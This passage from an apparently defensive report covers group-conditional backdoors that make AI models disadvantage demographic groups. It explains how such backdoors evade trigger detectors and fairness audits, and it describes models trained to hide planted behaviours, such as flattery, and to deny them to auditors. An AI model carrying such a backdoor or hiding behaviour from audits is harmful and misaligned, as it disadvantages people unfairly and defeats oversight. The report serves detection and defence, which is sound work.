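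| Attack | Caught by PICCOLO | PICCOLO's accuracy | Caught by DBS | DBS's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor, inserted words | 49 of 50 | 97% | 50 of 50 | 99% |
| Ordinary backdoor, sentence structure | 45 of 50 | 94% | 46 of 50 | 96% |
| Group-conditional backdoor | 6 of 50 | 54% | 9 of 50 | 58% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The accuracies of 54% and 58% overstate how well the detectors found backdoors, because most of their correct results were on clean models. They missed 82% to 88% of the group-conditional backdoors. If one model in ten had such a backdoor, a clean result from PICCOLO would lower the chance that a model had one only from 10% to about 9.2%.

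The formula helps explain the failure. Its sum covers inputs from every group, but the trigger works mainly on one. If a tenth of the detector's sample concerned the target group, Xue and colleagues' trigger, with its success rates of 91.1% on that group and 21.8% on the others, would produce the attacker's answer for only

0.1 × 91.1% + 0.9 × 21.8% ≈ 29%

of the sample. A detector looking for a string that works on nearly everything would discard it.

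Xue and colleagues therefore changed PICCOLO to search within each group separately. Accuracy rose to 70%, but that is 14 correct verdicts on only 20 models, 10 clean and 10 backdoored. Random guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time. The defender also has to guess which characteristic the attacker used, because a search by religion could miss a backdoor against women.

A newer method avoids having to choose a sample by examining only the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found an exact piece of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. The method was less reliable on eight models trained with a penalty meant to defeat it, where the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights but other words outranked it overall. Since the 14 were ordinary backdoors, it remains uncertain how well the method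 would work on a group-conditional one.

Triggers that are topics or writing styles are harder to reconstruct because they have no fixed string. One scanner generates text from a model without a prompt, since the model may repeat poisoned examples it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model whose trigger was a user's obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. A dialect trigger might be just as hard to recover this way.

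### Audits for hidden objectives

Since 2025, researchers have also tested auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a language model and asking people or AI agents to find it. In an early exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the reward models used to train it. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that this model had learned, for example, to put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Its method compares a fine-tuned model with the original to find words that fine-tuning made more likely, and "chocolate" was one of them. If someone had trained a model to be hostile to a group, the group's name might show up the same way.

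*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, with 56 models built from Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. The researchers gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or favouring Russia's interests, and trained it further not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

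The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, which had another model write many different openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text. Tools that examined the suspect model's internals helped less. On the hardest models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

None of the 14 behaviours targeted a demographic group. In the closest case, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When the agent had a tool that made the model write the user's messages, it discovered the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. An auditor could try the same tool on a model suspected of disfavouring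 a group, to see which kinds of user the model invents.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested behaviour aimed at demographic groups. The researchers trained small medical models to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more often in women, choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or give Asian patients low doses. An AI agent then audited the 163 models that had learned their bias well enough. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily.

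The models' reasoning probably explains much of the difference. When a model chose the biased answer, its reasoning relied on the patient's race 79% of the time, on gender 44% and on age 9%. Tools for inspecting the models' internals helped with the racial bias, but one of them misled the agent about age. It caused a model to mention a made-up lithium prescription, which the agent spent one run investigating. The agent did not test the patient's age in any run with that tool on that model.

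A paired test on age would have found the bias without relying on the reasoning. Wang, Bau and Wallace kept only age-biased models that gave the biased answer at least 60% of the time with the cue and at most 30% without it, a gap of at least 30 points. But an auditor has to think of testing age, and the researchers gave this one unusual help by telling it that the model might be biased and showing it ten sample answers, three of them to cases with the cue. The group cue was also the trigger, so the experiment doesn't show whether such an audit would find a backdoor with a separate trigger. All 163 models were biased, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

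Similar work on image generators includes *AutoDebias* (2025), which has a benchmark of 17 planted biases, including one about the skin colour of doctors. A second model looks at the generated pictures and lists features that keep appearing without being requested.

### Removing what the audit finds

A developer with trustworthy data can retrain the model from an earlier, clean version, but an organisation that has only the finished weights has to try to repair them.

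Fine-pruning removes neurons that ordinary inputs hardly activate, because a backdoor may depend on them, then trains the model a little more to restore its accuracy. Luo and Shu tested fine-pruning and spectral signatures, a filter that discards suspicious training examples, against their image-and-text backdoor. The table gives the results after two updates. "Trigger works" is the share of the target group's triggered images for which the model gave the attacker's answer.

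| Defence | Trigger works | Accuracy gap with trigger (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 14.6 |
| Spectral signatures | 89.6% | 16.1 |
| Fine-pruning at 30% | 76.6% | 5.7 |

Fine-pruning more than halved the gap, but the trigger still worked on three quarters of the target group's images. The gap was probably small because the model also made many mistakes on the other group's triggered images. An operator who judged the repair only by the gap would overestimate how well it worked. Luo and Shu say fairness audits would typically flag a gap of 5.7 points, but an audit would detect this gap only if its inputs contained the trigger.

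Developers often mix old examples into new training data so that a model doesn't forget earlier tasks. This practice, called experience replay, made things worse. With replay, the triggered gap reached 71.3 points after two updates, and the trigger worked on more than 98% of the target group's images. Luo and Shu reason that replay preserves whatever the model learned first, including the backdoor.

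The reported gap without replay is 58 to 69 points, but the main results for the same model and images give 27.6 to 33.0, so the size of the increase is uncertain. If the old examples included poisoned ones from the first stage, replaying them was also further poisoning. A hospital that had downloaded the model would normally have only its own records to replay.

Das and colleagues tried two other methods on their Llama 2 models with planted hostility to a topic such as abortion. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activity changes smoothly from one layer to the next, because triggers tend to cause irregular jumps. CleanGen does not change the weights and instead runs a second, clean model alongside. When the suspect model gives a high probability to a word that is unlikely under the clean model, CleanGen uses the clean model's output instead.

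The table shows average negativity for the basic version of each attack, in which the model was trained only on poisoned examples. A model without a backdoor scored 0.13 for negativity and 0.46 on the MMLU exam.

| Attack | No defence | After CROW | With CleanGen | Exam score after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Backdoor Attack | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
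| Virtual Prompt Injection | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Training on preference data | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

CROW worked well against two of the attacks but left models trained with Virtual Prompt Injection more negative than before. It also lowered exam scores for every model except the one trained on preference data, whose score had already fallen to 0.31 before the repair. CleanGen brought results close to normal for every attack and kept exam scores between 0.45 and 0.47.

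CleanGen needs a clean model to compare with the suspect one, and enough memory to run both at once. Das and colleagues used the Llama model they had started from as the clean model, but a buyer who trusted that model could use it instead of the suspect one. CleanGen makes more sense when the suspect model has a useful skill that the clean one lacks. A clean model can also have accidental biases, which CleanGen would leave in place.

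Repairs may become more precise as researchers learn where backdoors sit in a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a harmless backdoor that makes them switch language, and suppressed the switch by turning off selected internal features. A developer has to know the trigger to find the right features this way. Disrupting the whole pathway that carried the trigger also weakened the backdoor, but could damage the model's normal abilities.

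### Monitoring after release

Tests run before release may not include the attacker's trigger, but real use will if the attacker ever uses it. An operator can track the model's decisions by group each month and compare them with earlier months and with other groups.

Suppose a company gets 200 applications a month from the target group and normally rejects half. If an attack raised the rejection rate by 15 percentage points, the company could probably detect it from one month's figures. If the attack worked only when an occasional trigger appeared, and raised the overall rate by only 4 points, the company would need about six months of figures to have a good chance of noticing.

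Rejection rates don't show which decisions were wrong, and the operator often never finds out. An employer, for example, learns how well its recruits perform but not how the rejected applicants would have done. It can estimate this by having people judge a random sample of rejections without seeing the model's answer. It should also keep the inputs, where privacy law allows, so that investigators can look for what the mistaken cases have in common.

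Complaints can reveal problems affecting groups that nobody thought to test, but they are more likely to expose some attacks than others. People can see abuse that a comment filter has let through, but a patient whose pneumonia a model missed may never suspect the software, and a rejected applicant sees only their own decision. If several companies use the same downloaded model, they may each receive one complaint and dismiss it as a mistake. Sharing incident reports would make the pattern easier to see.

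A complaint also gives the auditor an input on which the model failed. If a backdoor caused the failure, that input contains the trigger. The auditor can change only the group cue and see whether the answer improves, then restore the cue and remove other parts one at a time. If changing the group cue and removing a particular phrase each improve the answer, the auditor has good evidence of a group-conditional backdoor. Repeating the test on other inputs would rule out a quirk of that one case.

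Outside auditors can do more with a model's weights and training data than by only querying it. They can use the weights to run trigger reconstruction and compare the model with the version it came from, and they can use the data to trace suspicious labels to their source. They also need proof that the model they inspect is the one customers use.

### What a cryptographic proof covers

A provider can use zero-knowledge proofs to prove facts about its model without revealing the weights. It first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights that prevents it from substituting a different model later. It can then prove that each decision came from the committed model, or that the model meets a fairness condition, such as a demographic parity gap of at most 5 points on a given dataset.

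Anyone can check the proof, so a provider can't show auditors one model and use another on customers. This prevents much of the cheating that designers of fairness audits worry about, though it takes a lot of computation for large models.

The proof covers only the committed model, the chosen dataset and the stated groups. If the dataset doesn't contain the trigger, a model with a group-conditional backdoor can still satisfy the statement being proved, and the proof will be valid. The proof also doesn't show that the dataset resembles the model's real users, that its labels are correct or that nobody alters a scan before the model receives it.

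One stronger statement would be that, for every possible input, changing the recorded group never changes the decision. If a model reads group membership from a table column, this would rule out any backdoor that depends on that column, whatever the trigger. It wouldn't help with text or images, where the model can work out the group from the rest of the input.

### Who can use each defence?

| Defence | Developer | Buyer | Outside auditor | Affected person |
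|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the training data | Yes | Rarely | With access to the data | No |
| Paired tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if they can submit two versions |
| Search for the worst-treated group | Yes | With labelled test cases | With labelled test cases | No |
| Trigger reconstruction | Yes | With the weights | With the weights | No |
| Audit for hidden behaviour | Yes | Through chat, or more fully with the weights | Through chat, or more fully with the weights | Hardly ever |
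| Pruning or retraining | Yes | With the weights | Can recommend it | No |
| Tracking outcomes by group | If customers share results | Yes | With the buyer's records | No |
| Complaints | Can investigate | Can investigate | Can combine and investigate | Can make one |
| Cryptographic proof | Can produce one | Can check it | Can check it | Can check it if published |

The developer can use nearly every defence, but this helps little if the developer planted the bias. A buyer who rents a model over the internet has far fewer options than one who downloads it, because trigger reconstruction and pruning both require access to the weights. Affected people can do the least on their own, but an organisation that represents them can collect their complaints and run paired tests on any service open to the public.
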